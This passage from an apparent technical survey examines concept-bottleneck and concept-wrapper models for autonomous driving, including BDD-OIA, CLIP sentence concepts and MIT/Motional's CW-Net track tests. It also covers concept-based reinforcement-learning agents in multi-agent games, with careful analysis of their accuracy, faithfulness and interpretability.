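The workers marked every possible action, while a driving log records only what the driver did. Motion sensors showed the original drivers moving right in only 94 of 11,236 training images. Most drivers wanted to go straight, so a model trained on such a log gets almost no examples of when it could have turned.

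The reasons are also unevenly distributed. "Traffic light is green" occurs 7,805 times and "no lane on the left" 150 times. The published counts also list a cyclist or other rider as an obstacle 5,255 times and a car only 233 times, which is implausible for city traffic, so two rows may have been swapped. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) repeats these figures.

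Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict actions and reasons together. An object detector, frozen during training, proposes objects in the image. A selection module picks the ten most relevant, and the network combines them with features of the whole scene. The last layers output the four actions and the 21 reasons in parallel. The loss is L_A + λ L_E, where L_A measures errors in the actions and L_E measures errors in the reasons.

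This loss has the same form as joint training of a concept bottleneck, but here the reasons are only a side output.

Training on reasons improved the model's predictions of actions. Xu and colleagues measured the improvement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. The average score over the four actions was 0.632 with λ = 0, where the reasons play no part in training, and 0.718 with λ = 1. For moves to the left, the score rose from 0.419 to 0.630. The label "stop because the light is red" gives the network more to learn from than "stop" alone. Developers could therefore have a motive to buy concept labels even if they do not care about explanations.

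The reasons were much less accurate, with an average F1 of 0.208 across all 21, or 0.422 with common reasons weighted more heavily. A car using this network would often choose a reasonable action but display a wrong reason or none.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, trained a model to predict the same 21 reasons and then predict the action from them. They trained both steps jointly, following the method of Koh and colleagues. The reasons were the only units in the first version's bottleneck, and a second version added nine units with no labels or names. The table compares average F1 scores.

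| Model | Actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, full network | 0.718 | 0.208 |
| Xu and colleagues, whole-scene features only | 0.679 | 0.206 |
| Sawada and Nakamura, 21 reasons | 0.610 | 0.292 |
| Sawada and Nakamura, 21 reasons and nine unnamed units | 0.658 | 0.342 |

Sawada and Nakamura warn that their models and the side-output networks are not directly comparable. The closest match is the network with whole-scene features only, because the bottlenecks also lack the features of individual objects. Against that network, the plain bottleneck loses about seven points on the actions and gains nearly nine on the reasons. (Sawada and Nakamura list a far lower action score, 0.392, for a whole-scene model, but Xu and colleagues report that figure for a different, simpler baseline.)

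The nine unnamed units recover most of the loss in action accuracy but make the model harder to interpret. When the researchers mapped which parts of an image activated one of these units, they found that it responded to a traffic sign, signals and the cars in front all at once. The larger model also computes the weight of every concept from the image, so the image can affect the action through the weights as well as through the concepts.

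Some later researchers replaced the trained action head with fixed rules, much like the hand-written controllers. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), a left turn is possible if at least one concept favours it, such as a green light for the left lane, and none rules it out, such as an obstacle or a solid line. Researchers also still test newer systems on BDD-OIA. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends each example in the dataset from one frame to fifteen. All these models label a scene with possible actions rather than steering the car.

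### Sentences as concepts

Echterhoff and colleagues predict a steering angle without concept labels from annotators. Their concepts are 643 sentences that describe traffic scenes. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list scenarios that could occur in traffic, each starting with "a photo of". Their requests were general at first, then specific to weather, lane changes or city driving. They also added scene descriptions that people had written for nuScenes, a data set of urban driving, and removed duplicates by hand.

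The value of each concept comes from CLIP, a pretrained model with one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, and CLIP's training makes the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. For an image x and a sentence s, the concept value is the cosine similarity

sim(x, s) = (image vector · text vector) / (length of image vector × length of text vector).

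Cosine similarity equals 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is not a probability, unlike the 0.9 for "stopped vehicle ahead" in the braking example, and there is no fixed value above which the sentence counts as true.

The action head is a Longformer, a network designed for long texts. It processes up to 240 frames, or one minute of driving, and compares each frame only with those in a window of eight. This takes about 1,900 comparisons instead of the 57,600 needed to compare every frame with every other. An extra position collects information from the whole sequence, which the head uses to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead.

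Echterhoff and colleagues want to predict the gap a driver keeps from the vehicle ahead, rather than a pedal command, for uses such as adaptive cruise control. They also want to explain why the gap changes. A driver may fall back because somebody cut in or because they now prefer more room.

The loss measures only errors in steering and distance. It has no concept term because there are no true concept values to compare predictions with. The paper describes the concept layer as pretrained. The method therefore resembles sequential training without the labelled stage.

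### Where the concepts lose

The researchers tested the model on parts of two data sets, Comma2k19 and nuScenes. Comma2k19 consists mostly of motorway commutes near San Francisco. They used 250 scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long and sampled at one frame a second. A tenth of these scenes, about 25 scenes or 500 frames, served as the test set.

The table gives the mean absolute error for models trained on one output at a time, with distances in metres. ResNet, ViT and CLIP are standard image networks whose features have no names. GapFormer is an earlier model for adaptive cruise control, and here it uses ResNet features. All the other rows use the Longformer.

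| Model | Comma2k19 steering | Comma2k19 distance | nuScenes steering | nuScenes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ViT | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.50 |
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet and 643 concepts | 0.37 | 2.43 | 0.97 | 4.80 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive, which is fair for distance on Comma2k19. There it beats every other Longformer, although GapFormer's error is less than a third as large. Its steering error on the same data is the largest in the table, over twenty times that of CLIP or ResNet. On nuScenes, its steering error is more than three times that of CLIP and GapFormer, and both GapFormer and ViT predict distance far better.

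The errors also vary for reasons that have little to do with concepts. With ResNet features, the distance error on nuScenes is 0.74 metres for GapFormer and 26.5 metres for the Longformer. When the researchers trained the concept model on both outputs together, its steering error on nuScenes fell from 1.89 to 0.36, but its distance error rose from 4.21 to 6.65. They report no significant difference between the two set-ups. Differences this large in a small test set suggest that a repeated run might produce quite different results.

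On Comma2k19, the distance error falls from 7.95 with CLIP's image vector as input to 0.97 with the 643 concept values. Each concept value is the similarity between that vector and a fixed sentence, so the concept values cannot contain anything about the image that the vector lacks. The improvement must come from the form in which the Longformer receives the information, or from chance in training.

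The 643 sentences also don't restrict the information much. CLIP's image vector has 512 numbers in these experiments, so 643 similarities are in principle enough to reconstruct its direction completely, just as enough equations determine all the unknowns. A layer this wide has readable labels but may not be a bottleneck in any useful sense.

Echterhoff and colleagues also tested smaller layers, using random subsets of the 643 sentences, and found the best overall results with 100. The errors on Comma2k19 were then 0.27 for steering and 0.22 metres for distance, and the distance error was lower than GapFormer's. They suggest that many of the sentences are nearly the same, such as several about pedestrians crossing, and that small images do not show details like the type of a warning sign.

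In another test, 270 sentences from GPT-3.5 gave a distance error of 0.89 metres on Comma2k19, compared with 1.77 metres for 270 sentences written by people. This is weak evidence that a language model writes better concepts, because changing the number of random sentences changes the error by even more than that.

### What the past measurements contribute

For each frame, the Longformer receives the concepts along with the recorded speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead from earlier in the drive. The controllers of Chen et al. and Sauer et al. also use the current speed, which is harmless because nobody would mistake speed for an explanation of what the camera recorded. Past steering and distance are different because they are earlier values of the quantities the model has to predict.

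If a car is closing on the one ahead at 2 metres a second, the gap shrinks by half a metre between frames at four frames a second, the rate used for Comma2k19. A program that repeated the last measured distance without using the camera would be wrong by half a metre, about half the concept model's average error.

With 48 random sentences, the distance error on nuScenes was 0.02 metres, which is implausibly small for distances of up to 70 metres judged from images 224 pixels wide. The model probably relied on the history of measured distances, although a lucky run or a misprint could also explain the result. Testing the model with the history alone and with the concepts alone would show how much each contributes, but the paper's tables include neither test.

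An intervention would address the same question. For example, one could lower the value of "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity" and see whether the predicted gap changes. One of the paper's conference reviewers asked for such tests and later judged that the rebuttal only partly addressed the concerns. The published conclusion mentions test-time interventions as possible future work.

The paper tests whether the concepts describe the scene. Crowdworkers watched 50 short videos from each data set and judged the three concepts that the model ranked highest. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma2k19 videos. In the individual judgements, however, only 58% of the concepts were marked correct on nuScenes and 52% on Comma2k19, and all three were correct in only about a fifth of cases.

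Even perfect descriptions would not show that the head uses them. The researchers found that gaps below 10 metres are associated with concepts about nearby vehicles, and gaps above 50 metres with "a clear view" or "at night". These associations are sensible, but they would appear even if the head ignored the concepts and used only the past distances.

### Training concepts and manoeuvres together

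Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues returned to human labels and a joint loss in *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025). Their model uses a front camera and a recording of where the driver is looking to predict which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make, such as a left turn, a lane change or a stop. It does not control the car.

Ten annotators worked on 1,568 video clips of 7 to 15 seconds. For each clip they marked which of 17 explanations applied, for example "road is clear ahead on the left lane", and settled doubtful cases by vote. One set of labels covers the whole clip, which takes far less work than labelling each frame but doesn't show when within the clip an explanation became true. Some combinations are very rare, with only two right turns in which the driver was nearing an intersection with a green light.

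A video network first groups related features across frames into a few clusters. A layer of 17 units then estimates the explanations. The model predicts the manoeuvre only from a weighted sum of those units, so the layer is a true bottleneck.

The bottleneck's effect on accuracy varied with the video network. Adding it lowered accuracy on manoeuvres from 74.8% to 74.1% with I3D and from 72.5% to 67.0% with VideoMAE. With MViTv2, adding the bottleneck and the clustering step together raised accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%. The data set is small, so a difference of one percentage point amounts to only a few clips.

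The most useful experiment varied λ, the weight of the explanations in the loss.

| λ | Manoeuvres correct | Explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 30.0% |

At λ = 0 the 17 units have no connection with their names, but the model still predicts nearly three-quarters of the manoeuvres. The model with λ = 0.1 predicts manoeuvres most accurately but gets almost all the explanations wrong, so a developer who tuned λ only for manoeuvre accuracy would choose a model whose display is nearly worthless. Even the setting in the table that is best for explanations gets fewer than a third of them right.

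The model also depends on a recording of the driver's gaze. Without it, accuracy on explanations dropped from 26% to 9% in one comparison, and accuracy on manoeuvres from 74% to 68%. A self-driving car has no driver's gaze to record, so the method would need another way to find the relevant part of the scene.

As an alternative to collecting new labels and retraining the whole network, *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts from the internal activity of a finished end-to-end driving model. It uses them to explain how the model scores each path the car could take. Changing those concepts improved the model's driving without retraining. The work on 643 sentences did not include this kind of manipulation. The method also leaves the original planner in place, as Kenny and colleagues did when they added concepts to the planner of a real car.

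## Adding concepts to a driving planner that is already trained

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds a concept layer to a trained driving network by replacing only the network's last layer, so a company doesn't have to rebuild a network that already works. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, built CW-Net and tested it on a real car.

Kenny and colleagues described CW-Net in a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026. The preprint gives the formulas, the error rates, and the results of three track tests and an online study that restaged those tests for 120 people. The published version reports further studies with scenes recorded on Las Vegas roads, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

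### From examples to types of situation

Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah presented a forerunner of CW-Net, the prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net), in 2023. PW-Net also wraps a finished policy, but it uses prototypes, which are specific situations that a person picks as examples. It compares the agent's current situation with each prototype and chooses an action based on which prototypes the situation resembles. Its explanations take the form "the agent turned left because this situation is like that one".

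CW-Net uses types of situation instead of single examples. "Close to cyclist" covers every recorded moment near a cyclist. Kenny and colleagues argue that types are more robust and show which part of the training data influences the car at a given moment. But although CW-Net can link a stop to a resemblance with recorded approaches to stopped vehicles, it cannot show what in the present scene produced the resemblance. With PW-Net, a person can at least compare the scene with the prototype. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

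Switching to types also requires more labels. A person can pick a handful of prototypes in an afternoon, but a concept classifier needs a large labeled training set.

### How the original planner chooses a path

Motional's planner works from a description of the scene, s, rather than from camera images. A separate perception module produces s from the sensor readings. The description covers the car itself, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then takes four steps.

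1. A scene encoder, H, compresses the description into a list of numbers, h.
2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes candidate trajectories τ₁ to τₖ, which are paths that the car could follow, with their timing.
3. A second encoder, E, combines the scene with each candidate and returns a list of numbers, zᵢ, for each pair.
4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single score, rᵢ.

The car follows the candidate with the highest score, where

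rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ)).

Motional trained the planner on 80 hours of expert human driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the experts' actions the best choice. The planner therefore gives higher scores to candidates closer to what a human driver would do. The numbers in zᵢ have no names, so the scores alone are not enough to tell why one candidate ranked above another.

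Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the planner was an earlier, experimental version of the company's system, with notable gaps that explanations could help to find.

### Replacing the last layer

CW-Net removes R and puts two parts in its place. A concept classifier, C, estimates the concepts from zᵢ, and a new reward layer, R′, computes the score from those estimates alone:

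r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ))).

H, E and C together act as the concept predictor g, and R′ acts as the action head f. The weights of H, G and E stay frozen. Three concepts matter in the track tests: "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A screen in the car shows their values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ together, with one loss for the concepts and one for the driving.

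The concept loss compares the classifier's output with the labelled type of scenario. The researchers used a focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the classifier already gets right. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p, the usual form is

−(1 − p)ᵐ log p,

often with m = 2. An easy example with p = 0.9 then contributes about 0.001, and a hard one with p = 0.1 about 1.9. Without the factor in front, the contributions would be 0.11 and 2.3. This should help with rare concepts, whose few examples would otherwise have little weight among thousands of easy ones.

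The driving loss compares the new scores with the choice of the original planner. If that planner picked candidate j, the loss is

−log [exp(r′ⱼ) / (exp(r′₁) + … + exp(r′ₖ))],

which is small when candidate j scores well above the others. The human driver's path plays no part at this stage. A developer can run the old planner on any recorded scene and obtain a target for free, so only the concept loss requires labels.

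CW-Net also learns to copy the old planner's faults, which is useful to an engineer who wants to find them. But its explanations strictly apply only to the car with CW-Net installed. The old reward layer computed its scores directly from zᵢ, so the old planner could choose the same path for different reasons.

### What the concept values have to carry

CW-Net computes a separate set of concept values for each candidate trajectory, which makes the percentages on the screen harder to interpret than those in the braking example. Take a case with invented numbers, in which the car can either stop or drive on and R′ computes

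3 × (approaching stopped vehicle) − (close to another vehicle).

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Drive on | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The car stops, and the screen shows "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%". If the value for driving on were also 0.8, its score would rise to 2.2 and the car would drive on, but the screen would still show 80%. The decision depends on the difference between the candidates, and the screen shows the values for only one of them.

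The planner can choose between candidate paths only if their concept values differ, because R′ gives the same score to candidates with the same values. As a type of scenario, "close to cyclist" describes the scene rather than any one path through it. If a classifier reproduced such labels perfectly for every candidate, the planner could not choose between them. To the extent that the labels are the same for all candidates, the planner must be using differences in the concept values that the labels do not define.

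The percentages can also hide differences in what R′ receives. In the preprint's formulas, its inputs are logits, the raw numbers that a final function converts into probabilities. With the standard sigmoid function, a logit of −5 corresponds to 0.7% and a logit of −8 to 0.03%. A supervisor would treat both as "absent", but R′ receives quite different numbers, so a concept that stays near zero on the screen can still affect the choice of path.

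Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concept values. The architecture does ensure this, but the value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may still affect the decision in ways that its name doesn't describe.

### 130 million examples, but of what?

MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. Labelling a single concept by hand, at one second per example, would take about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work. The labels are types of scenario, which software can assign from the recorded positions and speeds of road users.

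The published figure of 130 million probably counts pairs of a scene and a candidate trajectory rather than scenes, although MIT News gives no breakdown that would confirm this. The preprint gives 500,000 or 3 million scenes with 141 candidate trajectories each, which makes 70.5 million or 423 million pairs. The published figure falls between these totals and would correspond to about 922,000 scenes. At ten scenes a second, 130 million scenes would represent 3,600 hours of driving, 45 times as much as Motional used to train the planner.

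The two readings imply very different amounts of labelling for anyone planning to copy the method. A scene needs its labels only once, however many trajectories the planner considers, so the relevant number would be 922,000 labelled states. At one second per concept, labelling three concepts in every state would take an annotator about 770 hours. A company without automatic labels could do this, though it would be expensive, and it could probably label far fewer scenes because neighbouring ones are so alike.

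### Almost the same driving, with inaccurate concepts

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner in closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a large benchmark of recorded driving with a simulator. Every driving score differed by less than 1% between the two planners. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in a public nuPlan competition, though somewhat weak when starting from a stop.

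Averaging scores over many scenarios can hide differences in rare ones. In a benchmark of a thousand scenarios, two planners can behave differently in several and still have averages within 1% of each other. But the result is good evidence that the wrapper does little harm in ordinary driving, and it compares well with the accuracy losses from other concept bottlenecks.

The concept estimates were much less accurate. On held-out data, the preprint reports these averages:

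| Measure | Average | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of estimates that were right |
| Precision | 23% | Share of reported concepts that were really present |
| Recall | 77% | Share of present concepts that the classifier reported |
| F1 | 0.31 | Combination of precision and recall |

By these averages, more than three out of four reported concepts were false alarms. A yes-or-no concept with exactly these values would be present in about 16% of examples, and the classifier would report it in about 55%. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time but useless as an explanation. Scores also varied widely between concepts, and those for "close to cyclist" were near zero.

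Some of this inaccuracy may come from the frozen encoder. The planner was trained to imitate human driving, which did not require it to represent the concepts in a form that a classifier could easily recover. Koh and colleagues had the same difficulty when predicting concepts from an image network that was already trained.

The driving hardly changed even though all the information passed through such inaccurate estimates. If R′ had relied on the concepts in their stated meaning, its choices should have been noticeably worse. It is more likely that the concept values also carry other information about the candidates, as the argument about identical scores suggests. An experiment could test this by rounding the values to 0 and 1, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues did with their traffic signs, and measuring how far the driving scores fall.

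A false alarm can still be a faithful explanation of what the car did. If the classifier wrongly reports a stopped vehicle and the car brakes because of that report, the display correctly shows why the car braked. A supervisor can use the concept display to find out what the planner responded to, but should look at the road to find out what is there. One of the track tests depended on this difference.

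### Three unexpected results on the test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, and a support engineer and a researcher rode along. The driver controlled the car manually between tests, switched on self-driving mode for each one, and took over if the car became unsafe.

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the cause. The screen showed a high value for the concept "close to another vehicle", which suggested that the car was stopping because of some parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept value fell, and the car drove off.

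This test used a different version of the system, in which the concept classifier ran in parallel with the planner and had no influence on the path, so the claim of causal faithfulness does not apply here. Moving the car provides fairly good evidence that the parked cars mattered, although it also changed the car's starting position relative to everything else. The concept value would have fallen in any case, because any working measure of closeness to other vehicles falls as the distance grows.

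At another place, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

The researchers also aligned the recordings of the two stops in time and measured the distance between the curves, where a smaller distance means a closer match. The distances were 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 50%.

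The cone was clearly not the cause. CW-Net controlled the path here, so the concept values determined the choice, and the stopped-vehicle concept is a strong candidate. Removing the cone does not prove that this concept was responsible, since another concept value could have changed at the same time. A direct test would have been to overwrite the stopped-vehicle value for all candidate paths and check whether the planner still chose to stop. The display also does not show what at that location resembled a stopped vehicle. An engineer could start by checking whether the perception module had listed a vehicle that was not there, or whether the planner made the error from a correct list.

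The driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. Over time the driver noticed this and became more careful: in early tests the car took a running start from far back, and in later ones it started from a standstill closer to the cyclist.

The researchers then examined why the car had stopped. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have caused a collision. A separate, rule-based safety system overruled the planner and braked. The driver had been right to be careful, and the car's record of safe stops had been misleading.

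### What a low cyclist reading can mean

The cyclist test is the most impressive of the three, but a reading below 1% was not enough to show that the planner ignored cyclists. A concept's reading can stay low for several reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| Perception did not report the cyclist | Look for the cyclist in the list of detected objects |
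| The planner's inputs leave cyclists out | Read the specification of the inputs |
| The planner receives the cyclist, but its choice does not depend on it | Add and remove a cyclist in simulation and see that the path stays the same |
| The choice depends on the cyclist, but the classifier misses it | Run the same simulation and see that the path changes while the concept stays low |

In the last case, the planner would be responding to the cyclist through other concept values, such as "close to another vehicle", so a supervisor who saw only the low reading would be wrongly alarmed.

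How much a low reading should worry a supervisor depends on how well the concept normally works. Suppose the supervisor initially gives a 10% chance that the planner ignores cyclists. Suppose also that the concept is reported in 77% of encounters if the planner takes cyclists into account, and never if it does not. One low reading next to a cyclist then raises the 10% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23) ≈ 33%.

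If the concept stays low in front of every cyclist, whatever the planner does, the same reading leaves the chance at 10%. The cyclist concept had scored close to zero on held-out data, so the reading on the track was closer to this second case. It was weak evidence for the driver's conclusion, even though the conclusion was correct.

The later analysis resolved the question with evidence from outside the concept layer. The object list ruled out a perception failure, the input specification showed that the planner lacked the information it needed, and the chosen trajectories showed that the omission was dangerous. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives the same account of the published version, in which the experimental planner was not set up to use cyclist inputs.

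The preprint is somewhat inconsistent on this point. In its conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that training may have been at fault, either because the data contained too few cyclists or because the focal loss did not work well. But if the planner's inputs leave out what is needed to recognise a cyclist, more examples and a better loss would help very little, because the classifier can only use what the frozen encoder passes on. The remedy would be to add the missing inputs and retrain the encoder, which CW-Net was designed to leave unchanged.

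An engineer could also have found the fault without a test track. A near-zero score on held-out data for such an important concept is reason enough to check whether the planner receives the relevant inputs. Logging every time the safety system overruled the planner would also have revealed the problem, without any concept labels. The screen in the car displayed the planned trajectory, although the planned speed is not obvious from a line on a map.

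The concept display did help by giving someone a reason to investigate a car that appeared to be working. A team with limited time examines the cases that look wrong, so it would not normally investigate a stop in front of a cyclist.

### Tests of people's understanding

A test-track study with one driver cannot show how people in general respond to such explanations. The driver's growing caution, for example, might have come partly from practice with the car. Kenny and colleagues therefore restaged the three situations online for 120 participants, who imagined being the driver. One group received the CW-Net explanation for each situation, while the control group received a generic explanation so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. All participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken account, for example that the cone had caused the stop.

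| Group | Mean agreement with the mistaken account | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CW-Net explanation | 3.37 | 1.63 |
| Generic explanation | 5.46 | 0.89 |

The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Ratings also varied almost twice as much in the group with CW-Net explanations, so the explanations seem to have persuaded some participants much more than others.

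The study design measures persuasion more directly than understanding. A participant who reads that the car detected a stopped vehicle has reason to doubt that the cone was responsible, whether or not the explanation is true. A false but equally specific explanation might have lowered agreement just as much. Comparing faithful and false explanations would show whether people benefit from faithfulness or simply accept what the screen displays. The parked-car situation shows that the study could not distinguish these possibilities, because the explanation there came from the classifier that did not influence the path.

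The studies in the *Nature* version test how well people predict what the car will do, which is closer to what a supervisor needs. The Rundown describes two studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other measured situational awareness, meaning how well people grasp what is happening around the car and what will happen next. It analysed 99 participants, after excluding those who failed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a tougher comparison than a generic explanation, because speed and steering also help people predict what a car will do. The researchers reported that the concepts improved prediction, including for surprising events. The Rundown and MIT News do not report how large the improvement was.

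The recordings for the 99-person study came from public roads, and according to The Rundown, a person drove the car while the team collected them. Tomov writes more loosely of deploying CW-Net on an autonomous vehicle on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. With a person driving, the planner did not control the car, so the study can show that people became better at anticipating events in recorded scenes, but not that they would take over in time when the planner makes a mistake in traffic.

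As The Rundown reports, the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios and with one type of planner. According to the page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a production display must not distract them. Unlike a participant at home, a safety driver cannot study "approaching stopped vehicle: 35%" for as long as necessary. Nobody has yet shown that the explanations lead to earlier interventions or fewer crashes.

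## Agents trained by reward through a concept layer

Kenny and colleagues trained their concept layer to copy a planner that could already drive. An agent can also learn its concepts and behaviour together from scratch, with only reward guiding its behaviour. Researchers have mostly done this in games and simulators, where the software already contains the true concept values.

### One step of training

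The loss has the same form as in joint training of an image bottleneck, with a reward term in place of the error against an expert's action:

L = L_RL + λ L_C.

L_RL falls when well-rewarded actions become more likely. L_C is the concept loss and λ its weight, as before.

Take a robot that plays tag and has a single concept, "opponent in range". Its action head tags with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 4c)), where c is the concept estimate. With invented numbers, one training step goes like this:

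1. The robot acts. Its concept predictor g returns 0.3, so the head f tags with probability 0.31. The robot happens to tag.
2. The training program stores the transition. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. Grupen also stores the concept estimates and their true values.
3. The program computes the advantage, which is how much more reward followed than it had expected from that state. The tag succeeded, so let the advantage be +2.
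4. The program updates both parts. In simplified form, L_RL is −2 × log 0.31, the advantage times the log of the action's probability with the sign reversed. L_C is a squared error for a concept such as distance and a log loss for a yes-or-no concept.

L_C changes only g, because it compares g's output with the true concept values. L_RL changes both parts, because its gradient passes back through the head into the concept estimates. The two losses can therefore push a concept estimate in opposite directions. Suppose the opponent was out of range when the robot decided, so the true concept value is 0, but the tag worked only because the opponent then stepped forward. Raising the estimate from 0.30 to 0.31 would lower L_RL by about 0.055 and raise L_C by about 0.014. Training therefore raises the estimate, away from the true value, when λ = 1 and lowers it when λ = 10. The two effects cancel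 at a λ of just under 4.

If λ is small and such cases are common, the number labelled "in range" will gradually come to mean "tagging is likely to be rewarded". A longer concept list would make this shift less likely. If the list included the opponent's speed, the head could learn to predict the step forward without distorting another concept.

Grupen deliberately keeps the concept error out of the reward. An agent penalized for wrong concept estimates could increase its reward by avoiding the places where its estimates are poor.

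### Setting λ

Grupen tried nine values of λ between 0.01 and 10 and trained ten policies with each. Up to λ = 0.5, the agents earned as much reward as agents trained without the concept loss. Above 0.75 the reward fell, and from 5 upwards it dropped to zero in all but the easiest setting. At such values the gradient of L_C is much larger than the gradient of L_RL, so each update improves the concept estimates but hardly changes what the agent does with them.

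The agents without the concept loss used the same network, apparently including its narrow middle layer. The comparison therefore measures how much giving the units fixed meanings reduces performance, but not how much the narrow layer itself does.

A high reward doesn't show that λ is large enough. At λ = 0.01 Grupen's agents still scored well, and an agent with meaningless concept values might too, like the model that predicted drivers' manoeuvres well but explained them badly, so a developer has to measure concept accuracy separately. Grupen suggests first training an agent without the concept loss to learn what reward is achievable, then looking for a λ that gives accurate concepts without reducing the reward much.

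### Testing teamwork by overwriting concepts

You can't tell from a high score whether two agents cooperate or merely work side by side. In the 2022 workshop paper *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues used the agents' concepts to study such teams. Grupen's thesis describes the experiments in detail. The agents play Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer grid games. Each agent receives an image of the five-by-five cells around it and its own position and orientation.

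In the cooking game, two agents carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. Their concepts include where each agent is, which way it faces, whether it holds a tomato, a dish or soup, and how far the soup has cooked.

Grupen first overwrote all of an agent's estimates about its teammate. In one kitchen, which had ingredients and tools on both sides, pairs trained with the same reward had learned different strategies. Some pairs had divided the work, with one agent carrying tomatoes and the other carrying dishes, and their reward collapsed. In other pairs, each agent cooked on its own side, and these pairs lost no reward. In another kitchen, where a counter separated the agents and they had to pass items across it, the intervention brought every pair's reward close to zero.

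Grupen then overwrote one concept at a time. For pairs that cooperated, the reward fell only when he overwrote the teammate's orientation. To check that the agent wasn't failing just because the substituted orientation was absent from training, he repeated the test with orientations that the teammate often had, and the reward still fell. He also trained new agents without the orientation concept, and those came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup. A team that relies on one cue will probably do badly with an unfamiliar partner who behaves differently.

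Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself reveals a free rider, because disabling an agent that contributes nothing doesn't lower the team's reward. In one pair, one agent never moved, and the reward stayed the same.

Grupen also ran interventions during training, in a game where two teams try to capture each other's flag. When the red team began to win, one red agent depended on its estimates of itself, its team's flag and the attacking blue agent, while the other depended on its estimates of both flags and every player. He concluded that the first agent defended and the second attacked, and recordings of the game confirmed this.

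The most complicated case comes from Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river. Interventions lowered the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, which looked like cooperation. Grupen then drew a graph linking interventions that had similar effects. It had no link between Agents 1 and 2, but it had a strong link between Agent 1's estimates of where the nearest pollution was and which way Agent 4 was facing. Agent 4 cleaned the river, and Agent 1 used these two estimates to time its run for the apples that grew where Agent 4 had been. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, Agent 1 ran into Agent 2, and both lost reward. The graph showed where to look, but a link means only that two interventions had similar effects, so somebody still has to watch the game to find out why.

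These conclusions depend on the concept values keeping their stated meaning. To check this in Clean Up, Grupen replaced all the estimates with the true values. The reward fell slightly, which suggests a little leakage. The reward should have fallen much further if the head had relied heavily on information hidden in the estimates.

The game program supplied all the concept labels, because it must track every tomato's position to run the game. A real street has no such program, and a car's log doesn't record which way a pedestrian is facing, although a driver might well use that cue.

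### A game of tag with physical robots

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) took a similar design, called Concept Policy Models, from simulation to physical robots. In the game, defenders try to tag attackers before they reach a goal. Only the defenders learn, while the attackers follow one of three programmed strategies: sweep left, sweep right or move at random.

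A domain expert chose five kinds of concept:

- Range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag and within 36 degrees of straight ahead
- Strategy: which of the three strategies the attackers are following
- Target: which attacker this defender should pursue
- Orientation: the angle to each attacker
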